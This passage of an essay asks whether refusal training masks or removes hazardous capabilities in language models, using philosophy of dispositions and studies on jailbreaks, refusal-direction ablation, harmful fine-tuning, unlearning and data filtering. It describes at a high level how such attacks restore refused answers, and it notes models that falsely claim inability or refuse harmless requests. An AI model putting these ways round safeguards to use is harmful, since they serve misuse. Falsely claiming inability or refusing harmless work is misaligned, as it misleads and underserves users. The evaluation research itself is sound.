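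If he is right, developers should improve the mask and leave the capability alone. He opposes erasing dangerous knowledge because much of it has good uses and because a model often needs to know about a subject to recognise a harmful request. The second reason assumes that recognising harm and producing harmful answers depend on the same things inside the model.

### When the training alters the basis as well

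Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They identified weights that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. The altered models gave far fewer harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks, and kept most of their general ability. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers. When the researchers also stopped the models from refusing, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of a harmful answer.

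So a model can lose much of its ability to produce harmful answers and still recognise harm, which weakens one of Millière's reasons for leaving the capability alone. But the change also made the models worse at following instructions and more likely to refuse harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

Orgad and colleagues also made the same cuts in models that had not been through alignment training. Cutting harmful answers from these models usually reduced their general ability much more. The researchers also followed one family of models through its stages of training, and found that the separation went beyond refusal only once the model began learning from preferences between responses. Alignment training therefore seems to reorganise the weights behind harmful answers as well as add refusal. It does not remove those weights, because the aligned models still gave harmful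 answers under jailbreaks until the researchers made the cuts.

The causal basis of a hazardous capability has at least two parts, the knowledge and whatever turns that knowledge into an answer. On Lewis's analysis, a disposition requires a complete cause, so a model that has lost the second part is no longer disposed to supply a synthesis route, even if it still has all the chemistry knowledge. The loss may not last, since further training on harmful examples largely restored the answers. Some of these answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content.

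Refusal training can also lower a model's general ability, which researchers call a safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the fall in reasoning performance from before safety training to after. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained two reasoning models on direct refusals, and their accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 15.16 and 14.64 points. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found similar losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

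The reasoning tests were harmless, so the models had no good reason to refuse them. If the training weakened reasoning in general, it probably also weakened any hazardous capability that depends on reasoning. Small losses can matter a great deal in long tasks. If the steps of a ten-step procedure are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the procedure about 60% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it about 35% of the time.

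The loss of reasoning ability from refusal training may come more from the examples used than from learning to refuse. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that developers usually take safety examples from another model or from people, whose writing differs from the trained model's own. Compared with ordinary training on one set of direct refusals, rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output kept it about as safe and improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2%. Reasoning declined more when the examples were further from the model's own style.

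A lower score does not prove that the ability is gone, either. A model trained on many short refusals might have learned to stop thinking too soon, which would partly mask its reasoning. One could test this by prompting the model to reason for longer and checking whether its score recovers. The definition in *SAVeR$^2$* compares only performance before and after, so it covers both masked and lost reasoning.

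These studies support the mask reading for broad factual knowledge, at least in small and medium-sized open models. They give less reason to think that refusal training leaves every hazardous capability at full strength.

### Why "I can't" is weak evidence

Models often refuse by claiming to be unable. On the 330 harmful requests, Llama 2's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Developers have trained models to use this wording, so it may not describe the model's abilities. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI guidance that a refusal should normally consist of a brief apology and a "brief statement of inability to comply". "I can't help with that" can also mean that the speaker isn't allowed to.

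Several of the experiments above produced false claims of inability. Arditi and colleagues asked a Gemma model for three health benefits of yoga, and it listed them. When they strengthened the refusal direction, the model replied that it was unable to provide the information because yoga could be dangerous. Joad and colleagues found that the choice of direction affected whether the model cited safety, the law or impossibility when it refused. Qi and colleagues tested base models that normally complied with most harmful requests, but these models rarely gave harmful answers when they had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The text after such an opening may simply be a likely continuation of it.

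Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes a subtler case. In an 86-turn conversation, a model readily assessed outside companies but repeatedly said that the function was not available when the subject was its own developer. This is only one conversation, and the model may have lacked some of the information it needed.

A model's claim that it can't do something is evidence of incapability only to the extent that an incapable model would make the claim more often than a capable one. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely as not to be able to supply a synthesis route. If a capable model would say "I can't" 96% of the time and an incapable one 98% of the time, hearing it should raise her estimate that the model is incapable from 50% to only about 50.5%. The claim would be much stronger evidence if capable models rarely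 made it, as may be true when a model without internet access says that it can't open a web page.

Developers could make refusals less misleading by training models to word them differently. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to be open about not helping, and never to give a deliberately poor answer while implying that it is doing its best (quoted in Zvi, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). A model that followed this would say "I won't" where others say "I can't". That would be more honest, but an evaluator still could not tell whether the model would have succeeded if it had tried.

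## Can a model mask its own capability?

Refusal training adjusts the same weights that hold a model's knowledge of chemistry, so if it masks a capability, the mask is intrinsic to the model. Some philosophers think that intrinsic masks don't exist, and that a thing with a built-in blocker lacks the power that seems to be blocked. On this view, a model whose own weights make it refuse would lack the capability, even if researchers found extensive knowledge of chemistry inside it.

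### Strong men, aluminium and birds

The philosopher Randolph Clarke imagines a man who can lift heavy objects but then acquires an inner property that saps his strength whenever he touches one. Clarke thinks the man is still strong when he isn't touching anything heavy, so the inner property is an intrinsic fink. His example of an intrinsic mask comes from a childhood game of American football in which he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He thinks he was able to score but was also disposed to drop the ball while running, and that this disposition masked his ability. Kittle notes in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (2015) that Anthony Everett and Michael Fara also accept built-in interference.

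*On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions* (Tugby, 2016) identifies two reasons behind this view: the man has the same muscles as people who are clearly strong, and an internal fink does the same causal job as an external one. Most philosophers agree that Lewis's glass is fragile while the sorcerer stands guard over it, so on this view it should not matter if the protection is inside the glass.

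Toby Handfield thinks it does matter. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, he has the sorcerer cast the spell in advance, so that the glass keeps its ordinary structure but will turn rubbery as soon as anyone strikes it. He finds it far from clear that this glass is fragile. He argues that when we attribute a disposition to something, we judge its whole internal state, which includes the enchantment but not a sorcerer standing nearby. Whether something is a triangle, by contrast, depends only on its geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sungho Choi's example of a triangle that would become a rectangle if anyone started to count its corners, but is still a triangle until then.

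To test for a disposition, Choi first asks whether the thing would give the response if the stimulus came. If it wouldn't, Choi asks whether an exact duplicate, under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. Johnston's packed cup fails the first test but passes the second, since an unpacked duplicate would break. The enchanted glass fails both because every duplicate has the enchantment too. A refusal-trained model also fails both when someone asks it plainly for a synthesis route. A copy of the weights run without any filter would still refuse, because it has the same refusal training.

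Choi also argues that Clarke's reasoning leads to absurd conclusions. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals rust, but on contact with oxygen it forms a dense oxide skin that protects the metal underneath. (Strictly, only iron rusts, so the disposition must be to go on corroding.) If the man is still strong because he has a strong man's muscles, then by the same reasoning aluminium is disposed to rust and its oxide skin masks the disposition. Similarly, a healthy bird is heavy enough to fall, so it must be disposed to drop out of the sky, and its ability to fly masks that disposition. Choi thinks that anyone who accepts Clarke's cases but rejects these needs a principled way to tell them apart.

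### Interference that lasts

In a related debate about what it is to follow a rule, C. B. Martin and John Heil proposed that a person who makes mistakes in arithmetic can still be disposed to add correctly, because finks or masks explain the mistakes. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird accept this explanation when a loud noise causes the mistakes, but not when the person's own poor memory does.

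They compare two people who drink milk. Joon's body doesn't make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, so he adds some to his milk. He is still lactose intolerant, and the added lactase is an antidote. Jim's body makes its own lactase, which works the same way in his gut, but nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant and has a built-in antidote.

In an opposing case from Fara, lemons give a man a stomach-ache, but today he has drunk milk, which will protect him for a while. Fara thinks the man is still disposed to get a stomach-ache from lemons, but concedes that an operation to make him digest acid better would remove the disposition. Handfield and Bird are not sure the milk counts as part of the man yet, but they adjust their claim to allow for the case. They now say that a disposition is absent if the interference is both intrinsic and relatively permanent.

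By that standard, refusal training removes capabilities. Its effect lasts as long as the weights do, just as the changed chemistry lasts after the operation, so it resembles the operation more than the milk. A steering vector that software adds for a single request would be closer to the milk.

But how long the interference lasts seems a poor guide. Tugby reports Choi's example of a brick that keeps changing from a rectangular block to a sphere and back. While it is rectangular, it is not disposed to roll, even though its shape is temporary. The meaning of "permanent" is also unclear for a model. If it means hard to remove, whether the same weights have a capability could depend on whether the person running them knows how to edit them, which is an odd result in a debate about what is intrinsic.

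Handfield and Bird also leave room for the view that a refusing model is still capable. They say a capacity is weaker than a disposition, so a person can be capable of smoking without being disposed to smoke. They think lasting internal limits can take away capacities too, since nobody has the capacity to add numbers so long that reading them would take more than a lifetime. But a lifelong dislike of cigarettes is also internal and lasting, and it doesn't make anyone incapable of smoking. Refusal training seems more like the dislike than the limit of a human lifespan. Handfield and Bird might therefore accept that a refusing model is capable of supplying the route and deny only that it is disposed to.

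They also remark that the dispositions they are discussing don't involve chance. They find it much easier to accept that one thing has two opposed dispositions if both are probabilistic. Language models' answers are partly random, so the probabilistic case is the relevant one.

### How often the response must follow

Kittle's answer to Choi uses probability and the idea, similar to Fisher's, that circumstances help to define a disposition. For example, a metal rod may be disposed to break when dropped in a laboratory at 10 to 20 kelvin, but not when dropped in a kitchen.

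The bird then looks less puzzling. It is disposed to fall in a vacuum or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres, and neither claim is absurd. Choi's claim sounds absurd because he seems to mean ordinary circumstances, where the bird would fly.

Dispositions also differ in how reliably the response has to follow. A man can be irascible even if he gets angry only half the times someone provokes him. If a bird must fly in 90% of a set of cases to count as disposed to fly in them, it can't fall in more than 10% of those cases. With lower thresholds, a thing can have two opposed dispositions. A young player might count as disposed to score if he succeeds on 30% of his attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it on 20% of his runs. Clarke could have had both, and one could have masked the other. Kittle concludes that it is absurd to attribute two opposed dispositions to one thing if both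 have high thresholds and either their circumstances are the same or one's circumstances include the other's.

Suppose a model refuses 99% of plain requests for a synthesis route and answers the other 1% correctly. If a model must answer half of such requests to count as disposed to supply the route, this one is disposed only to refuse. Kittle sets a low threshold for the disposition to score because even the best players seldom score, so a high threshold wouldn't help classify players. For nerve agents, one correct answer may be enough to do harm, which is a different reason to set the threshold low. If the model's answers are independent, somebody who asks 69 times is more likely than not to get the route. With a threshold of 1%, the model has both dispositions, and the disposition to refuse masks the disposition to supply the route in most cases.

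The verdict also depends on which requests we include in the circumstances. Suppose the same model answers 60% of requests that someone has disguised with a jailbreak. If plain requests make up a share *s* of all the cases, the model supplies the route in this proportion of them:

0.01*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*)

| Share of cases that are plain requests | Cases in which the model supplies the route |
|---|---|
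| 100% | 1% |
| 90% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 30.5% |
| 10% | 54.1% |

With a threshold of 30%, the model has the capability in the last two rows and lacks it in the first two, although its weights are the same in every row. Kittle's account doesn't determine which mix to use. Manley and Wasserman face the same problem of how to count possible cases.

Kittle's rule is also slightly too strict. Suppose only 10% of the cases are plain requests and the model answers every disguised one. It refuses 99% of plain requests and supplies the route in 90.1% of all cases. Both figures are high, and the wider set of circumstances includes the narrower one, but the figures don't conflict. The rule needs to account for the narrower set's share of the wider one.

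Choi (2017) replies in *Against Intrinsic Interferers* that Kittle's attempt fails and that there is no foreseeable way to separate the good cases from the absurd ones. But Choi's own position has trouble with chance. As Kittle describes it, a thing is disposed to give a response only if it would do so in every relevant case. A model that refuses 99% of plain requests would then be disposed neither to answer nor to refuse them. Choi could say that the model is disposed to refuse with a probability of 99%, but it would then also be disposed to answer with a probability of 1%, which is the disposition that worries a safety evaluator.

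### Batfink

Lauren Ashwell has objected that if a thing lacks the power its built-in blocker is supposed to block, the blocker seems redundant. Tugby develops this point with an imaginary robot called Batfink, which carries enough electric charge to kill a person. A modulator inside Batfink disconnects the battery whenever someone touches it, so no one is harmed. If Batfink is not disposed to electrocute people, it is hard to see why it needs the modulator. Similarly, if a refusal-trained model has no capability to help make a nerve agent, it is hard to see what the training protects anyone from.

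Tugby admits that opponents of intrinsic masks have an obvious reply. Batfink needs the modulator because it would *gain* the disposition if someone took the modulator out. Likewise, they can say that refusal training protects people by keeping the model from having the capability.

Tugby then asks what Batfink would gain if the modulator were removed and nothing else changed. The robot already had the battery, so the only new facts are that it has no modulator and that its remaining parts are now all its parts. Tugby argues that neither fact could give a robot the power to kill, because what is new in both is an absence, and only things that are present can cause anything. He concludes that Batfink had the disposition from the start.

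Handfield could answer that he is making a claim about words. He describes his view as a conceptual truth about when we apply the term "dispositional", and warns against picturing a physical contest that the disposition loses. He can therefore agree that the battery alone would cause any electrocution, and still hold that "disposed to electrocute" is a description of the whole robot, which removing the modulator would make true without adding a new cause. Tugby's argument is much stronger if we grant his assumption that dispositions are real features of things, with a basis in what is present.

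Choi's *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks* (2019) also challenges the defenders. Interference can work in reverse, by conferring a capability when it is tested. Choi argues that the defenders' reasons for accepting ordinary built-in interference also give them reason to reject the reverse kind, although it seems that either both kinds are possible or neither is. Suppose a model has never stored a synthesis route but reliably works one out whenever asked. We would say that it had the capability all along, not that its own reasoning conferred it when the question came. But if we count an internal process that reliably produces the answer as part of what the model can do, perhaps we should also count one that reliably blocks it. A defender could reply that the reasoning helps to produce the answer, as the battery helps to produce the shock, while a blocker does not.

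### Tugby's two conditions

Tugby turns the example into a test. A thing has a disposition with a built-in fink or mask if it meets two conditions:

1. It has a part that we would ordinarily think confers the disposition.
2. Someone could physically remove the supposed blocker without making any other positive change to the thing.

Batfink meets both, and so does the flying bird, since somebody could remove its wings. Tugby accepts that the bird is disposed to fall, because it has to work constantly to stay in the air. Kittle agrees with Choi that this would be a strange thing to say of a bird in ordinary flight, so the defenders disagree with each other about which cases are absurd.

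A brick is not disposed to roll, although someone could chisel it into a sphere just by removing material. The brick meets the second condition, but Tugby thinks it fails the first because it has no spherical part in the ordinary sense of "part". If it did, it would also have star-shaped and dog-shaped parts.

Aluminium fails the second condition. It forms its oxide skin by nature, so the only way to prevent this is to turn it into something else, such as an alloy, which has new positive properties. Tugby compares it to Sydney Shoemaker's example of a knife-shaped piece of butter, which would cut wood if it turned into steel. The butter has only a conditional power, meaning it would gain the power to cut after a substantial change. A model that never learned chemistry is like the butter. It could supply a synthesis route after enough further training, but nobody would say it has a masked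 capability now.

Tugby offers the two conditions as jointly sufficient, so a thing that meets both has the disposition, but failing one doesn't show that a thing lacks it. Yet he infers from aluminium's failure to meet the second condition that it is not disposed to rust. The test doesn't support that inference. He already shares Choi's intuition about aluminium, so he can say at most that his test gives no reason to abandon it. We have no comparable intuition about refusal-trained models, and a model that fails the test could still have the capability.

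### Applying the test to weights

Refusal training can closely resemble Batfink. A developer can leave the pretrained weights unchanged and train a separate set of numbers, which the software adds to the weights when the model runs. Deleting the extra numbers restores the pretrained model exactly. If that model could supply a synthesis route, its weights confer the capability and the extra numbers are a removable blocker, so the refusal-trained model meets both conditions.

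She can also merge the two sets. Suppose one pretrained weight is 0.80 and the extra number for it is −0.05. Given an input of 2, the unmerged model computes 1.60 − 0.10 = 1.50. The merged weight is 0.75, and 0.75 × 2 is also 1.50. Apart from rounding, the two versions behave identically on every input. But the merged model has no separate blocker and no longer contains the pretrained weights. Under Tugby's test, the unmerged version therefore has the capability, while the merged version's status is left open. Yet it is hard to believe that adding the numbers together destroyed a capability. Training that changes the weights directly produces a model like the merged one.

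To apply the first condition to such a model, we have to find the part that confers the capability. If the model's knowledge of nerve agents is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, nothing in the model corresponds to Batfink's battery. We could call the relevant pattern of weights a part, but that raises the problem of the brick. Someone free to pick any weights from among billions might find collections that would do all sorts of things by themselves. Tugby relies on ordinary opinion, which doesn't help here because most people have no view about which weights confer which capabilities. A better guide would be an experiment in which switching off one pattern removes correct chemistry from the model's answers and changes nothing else.

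Handfield and Bird raise a further difficulty with the example of a pocket calculator whose display and memory can hold only ten digits. They question the claim that its processor can add any two numbers and that the other components get in the way. Adding long numbers, they argue, means going through them digit by digit and carrying, which probably needs the memory as well. We would also need a reason to judge the calculator by its processor alone rather than by its processor and memory together. A model presents the same difficulty. The weights that encode facts about nerve agents can't answer a request by themselves, since other parts of the network have to read the question and write the reply. If those parts also help produce refusals, including them brings back the blocker we were trying to leave out.

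Whether the second condition holds depends on how we describe the model. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by removing one direction from the model's activations. Suppose a model has only two activations, with values (3, 1), and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of refusal present is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and subtracting 2.6 times the refusal direction leaves (1.44, −1.08). If we describe the model by its individual activations, this looks like a positive alteration, because both values have changed and one is now negative. But the value along the direction at right angles to refusal, (0.8, −0.6), is 1.8 both before and after, so the model has only lost its refusal component if we describe it by directions.

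The second description seems better if the directions correspond to what the model is doing. But refusal in real models involves several overlapping directions, and suppressing it has some effect on other tasks, so the blocker may be harder to remove cleanly than Batfink's modulator. Retraining a model until it complies would be weaker evidence that it meets the condition, because retraining can also add knowledge.

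The test therefore gives a clear result only when the refusal training is stored in separate weights. For most refusal-trained models, it gives at best qualified support for the claim that the capability is masked, and it never shows that the capability is absent.

### Whether the two sides predict anything different

The dispute matters less for most current models, because they answer some disguised requests. Choi's tests use exact duplicates in different surroundings, and a duplicate of the model's weights can receive a jailbreak prompt. If the disposition is to supply the route when asked in any wording, opponents of intrinsic masks can accept that the model has it to some degree. They need only deny that it is disposed to supply the route when asked plainly. The two sides disagree most about a model like Harding and Sharadin's perfectly trained one, which refuses under every possible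 prompt.

| Model | If intrinsic masks are possible | If they are not | What both sides should predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses plain requests but answers some jailbreaks | It has the capability, and its training masks it when someone asks plainly | It is disposed to answer the jailbreaks but not the plain requests | Someone who finds a jailbreak gets the route |
| Refuses under every prompt, though its weights contain what it needs | It has a masked capability | It has no capability, but would gain one if someone removed the refusal | No prompt works, but someone who edits the weights may get the route |
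| Refuses under every prompt and never learned the chemistry | It has no capability | It has no capability | No prompt works, and removing the refusal doesn't help |

Both sides can accept the same facts about what is in the weights and what would happen if someone changed them, so neither has to make a different prediction about any of these models. They disagree about whether to describe the second model as having a capability that something blocks or as being close to having one. Tugby still considers this a real question about the model's properties, but no experiment on the second model would answer it.

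The choice of words can still mislead people. If an opponent of intrinsic masks reports only that the second and third models lack the capability, she leaves out the difference that matters most to anyone deciding whether to publish their weights. She would have to add that a small change would give the capability to the second model but not to the third. A defender who reports that the second model's capability is masked conveys that difference, but he still has to say how much work removing the mask would take.

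## What fine-tuning and jailbreaks show

Evaluators often look for a masked capability by defeating the safeguard. Suppose a model refuses to give a synthesis route, but gives a correct one after being jailbroken or fine-tuned. The conclusion that it could have supplied the route all along follows only if the attack did nothing except remove the block. An attack can also help produce the answer, in which case the success is partly the attacker's doing. Or it can make the model worse at the task, in which case a failure is little evidence about what the model could do before.

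### Jailbreaks leave the weights alone

A jailbreak is a prompt, so it doesn't change the model's weights. If a model reliably gives correct routes when jailbroken, it has the capability, and nobody needs to infer this from the behavior of a different model.

The main exception is a prompt that contains the answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models on text with documents about dangerous biology removed, then tested them on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they could take the facts from it. An evaluator who jailbreaks a model therefore has to check what the prompt supplied, especially if it includes sample answers on the forbidden topic or if the model has a search tool.

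The answer also has to be correct. It takes an expert to judge whether weapon instructions would work, but most jailbreak research relies on people or other models to judge whether an answer looks harmful.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions whose answers are easy to check. They told some models in the system prompt not to answer questions about maths or biology, and fine-tuned others to refuse them. They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and measured how much accuracy each one cost:

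tax = (a₀ − a₁) / a₀

Here a₀ is the model's accuracy before anyone taught it to refuse, and a₁ is its accuracy on the questions it answered under the jailbreak. As with Harding and Sharadin's protocol, the questions a model answers may be easier or harder than the rest.

A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. When instructed not to answer maths questions, it refused 99.6% of them. The most damaging jailbreak reduced its accuracy by about 91%, so only about 8% of its answers were right. But a second instruction to answer did not reduce its accuracy, and fine-tuning it on ordinary questions and answers lowered it only a little.

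The most damaging jailbreak removed one mask, the refusal, but added another, so an evaluator who had tried only that jailbreak might have wrongly concluded that the model was bad at maths. By Turyn's definition, a confusing prompt masks a capability even if the stimulus is the model's own attempt, because it makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The best result from any attack is therefore a better guide to what the model can do than the average. It also limits how much damage the refusal training can have done, because if some attack restores full accuracy, the training cannot have destroyed anything the test measures.

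Nikolić and colleagues also tested a commercial model's own safety training. They reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs and drug trafficking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. The strange subject matter might have confused the model even without a jailbreak, so they wrote a second version of each problem about things like unicorns and potions, and kept only the problems the model solved in that form. Jailbreaks then reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

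They found no sign that larger models lose less accuracy, or that harder problems lead to larger losses. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of science questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning lost 7.7%. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. With only five sets of questions, Zhu and colleagues treat the link with reasoning as suggestive.

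The disagreement about size probably comes from differences between the models tested. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, all weaker than the best Claude models of 2026. Many of the jailbreaks in the later work disguise the question, and weaker models often could not decode it. How well a model decoded the question correlated at 0.79 with how well it answered. A weak model that fails such a test may know the answer but not have understood the question, so its failure doesn't show whether it has the capability.

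All five sets of questions were multiple choice, which makes the losses look smaller than they are. On questions with four options, a model that guessed every answer would score about 25%. If a model's score falls from 80% to 74%, it has lost 7.5% of its accuracy but about 11% of its advantage over guessing. Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment with a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40% on a task that required the model to act over many steps. Even so, the strongest automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested reduced Opus 4.6's performance on the science questions by only 2%. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

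Jailbreaks can also make a model answer in an unusual style, such as a fictional character's, so it matters whether capabilities carry over between styles. In some small experiments, researchers trained models on two tasks at once, each in its own style, for example bold type for one and plain type for the other. They then tested each task in the other style. The models did almost as well after the switch on simple tasks, but noticeably worse on chess puzzles. Models that had learned to reason step by step before answering also struggled when they had to answer at once. The results are rough, partly because the models sometimes didn't switch styles when instructed, but they suggest that a model can show less of a capability in the style a jailbreak imposes than in its usual style, particularly on hard tasks.

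### Fine-tuning produces a different model

Because fine-tuning changes the weights, Harding and Sharadin count the result as a second model, whose abilities may differ from the first's. They still allow the indirect inference that if the second model succeeds after very little further training, compared with the original training, the first probably had the capability already. A short course of training can change how a model responds to a request, but it is unlikely to teach the model much chemistry.

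When fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, it is stronger evidence that the model already had the harmful capability if the new training data is unrelated to the hazard. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which even fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened refusal training. Those examples could hardly have taught the models how to do harm. Suppressing the features behind refusal provides even stronger evidence, because it adds no information.

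O'Brien and colleagues ran a version of this test on their filtered models and a model trained on the full data. They first applied circuit breaking, a method meant to scramble a model's processing of hazardous text, to the full-data model, which lowered its scores on questions about dangerous biology. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not improve. Since both kinds were trained on the same articles, the circuit-broken model can't have learned the answers from them. The answers must already have been in its weights.

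The two explanations are harder to separate when the new data does concern the hazard. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published its weights, to find out what an attacker could do with it. They made one version by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. It refused almost nothing, and with a little tuning of the training settings it kept its general abilities. For a second version, they added training in biology and web browsing. They assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

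On one biology test that asks for long written answers, the original model scored zero because it refused. During the retraining, its score rose above that of human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvements across their tests partly to the loss of refusals and partly to new ability. Comparing the two versions helps separate these causes, because any lead the second has over the first must come from the extra training and the browsing rather than from ability that refusals had hidden.

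The second version still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although Wallace and colleagues had built training data for that task. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, "High" means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. This is also good evidence about the original model, because if a well-funded effort to teach and unlock a capability fails, the model is unlikely to have had it beforehand.

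A successful jailbreak is strong evidence that a model has a capability, but a failed one is weak evidence that it lacks it. Heavy retraining is more informative when it fails. Failure is good evidence that the original model lacked the capability, but success shows little about that model because the retraining may have supplied the ability.

### Hidden facts and missing facts

Some developers go beyond training a model to refuse and try to remove its dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Successful unlearning destroys the causal basis of the capability, but if the knowledge only becomes harder to reach, unlearning is another intrinsic mask. Evaluators used to test unlearning by counting how many steps of retraining brought the knowledge back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that this count has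 no reliable baseline. A model that answers correctly after 500 steps may have recovered the old knowledge or learned it again from the retraining.

They propose a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the model's weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, the original model would have learned something different, but the weights after successful unlearning would be no different, apart from the randomness of training. Someone who inspected those weights would have no better chance of working out the year than someone who guessed.

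This is a stronger requirement than losing a capability, because a model might retain a trace of the answer that no prompt could bring out.

This quantity is hard to calculate for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised an experiment. They take a set of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Learning the year of one event should not help with another, so if the model now does well on the held-out facts, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

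The model was a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, and the retraining used 628 questions. After each of three unlearning methods, one of which was training on wrong answers, retraining raised the model's accuracy on facts learned in pretraining to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. In one case Deeb and Roger made the unlearning so severe that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of the lost knowledge.

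The researchers also checked their test on cases where they knew the right answer. They invented names and birth years, so that no model could have learned them in pretraining or worked one out from another. After retraining on some of the birth years, a model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the others, compared with 25% for guessing. They then built a model in which unlearning could not remove the birth years, by storing them in the first half of its layers, freezing those layers, and applying unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell from about 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%.

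In a more ordinary test with the birthdays, two of the three unlearning methods seem to have worked. The models recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, so they scored below 35% themselves, close to the score of a model that never learned the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that information from recent fine-tuning is easier to remove than information from pretraining. If so, evaluators who test unlearning on facts they have just taught a model could be too optimistic.

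The test can miss hidden knowledge, because if a method hid each fact in a different way, uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest. The test also works only for knowledge that comes in separate pieces. Nobody could divide the ability to write computer code into parts so independent that practising one didn't help with another, and the same is probably true of the ability to plan a synthesis.

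### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, the other half of the comparison, have 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The table gives scores before any retraining. In the first test, the model is given four possible answers and picks one. In the second, it is not given the options together, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

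| Model | Dangerous biology, options shown | Dangerous biology, options not shown | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Looser filter in the last stage only | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on both biology tests. The strictly filtered model did no better than that when the options were not shown, but it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when they were. Some of that lead may come from clues in the options. On the full version of the test, always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, though O'Brien and colleagues had already removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Both scores rose by about two points, so unfamiliarity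 with the format does not explain the difference.

They then retrained the models on about 24,000 papers related to dangerous biology, going through the set twice. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. The next table compares these results with the others. The experiments used different models and tests, so figures in different rows are only roughly comparable.

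| Kind of model | Before retraining | Retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse (Wallace and colleagues) | Zero on one biology test, because it refused | Reinforcement learning, for an attacker with a seven-figure budget | Above human experts on that test |
| Unlearned, with the facts known to remain (Deeb and Roger) | 35% | Questions about other birthdays | 83% |
| Never taught the birthdays (Deeb and Roger) | No knowledge of them | Questions about other birthdays | At most 31.2% |
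| Filtered training data (O'Brien and colleagues) | 24.4% to 35.4% | 305 million tokens on dangerous biology | Substantial resistance throughout |

Retraining the filtered models took about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and about 34 hours of GPU time compared with roughly 15,600. Under Harding and Sharadin's rule about "very little" further training, this would count as very little. An unlearned model, though, needed only a few hundred questions. The size of the retraining is informative only when compared across models.

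Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data doesn't make the model safe in every setting. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with a prompt containing the relevant facts. Their models were also weak and not trained to hold conversations. Filtering seems to suit precise knowledge better than general behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from pretraining data, and this sometimes made their models easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be toxic without knowing any rare facts, but can learn the details of a pathogen only from a small set of documents.

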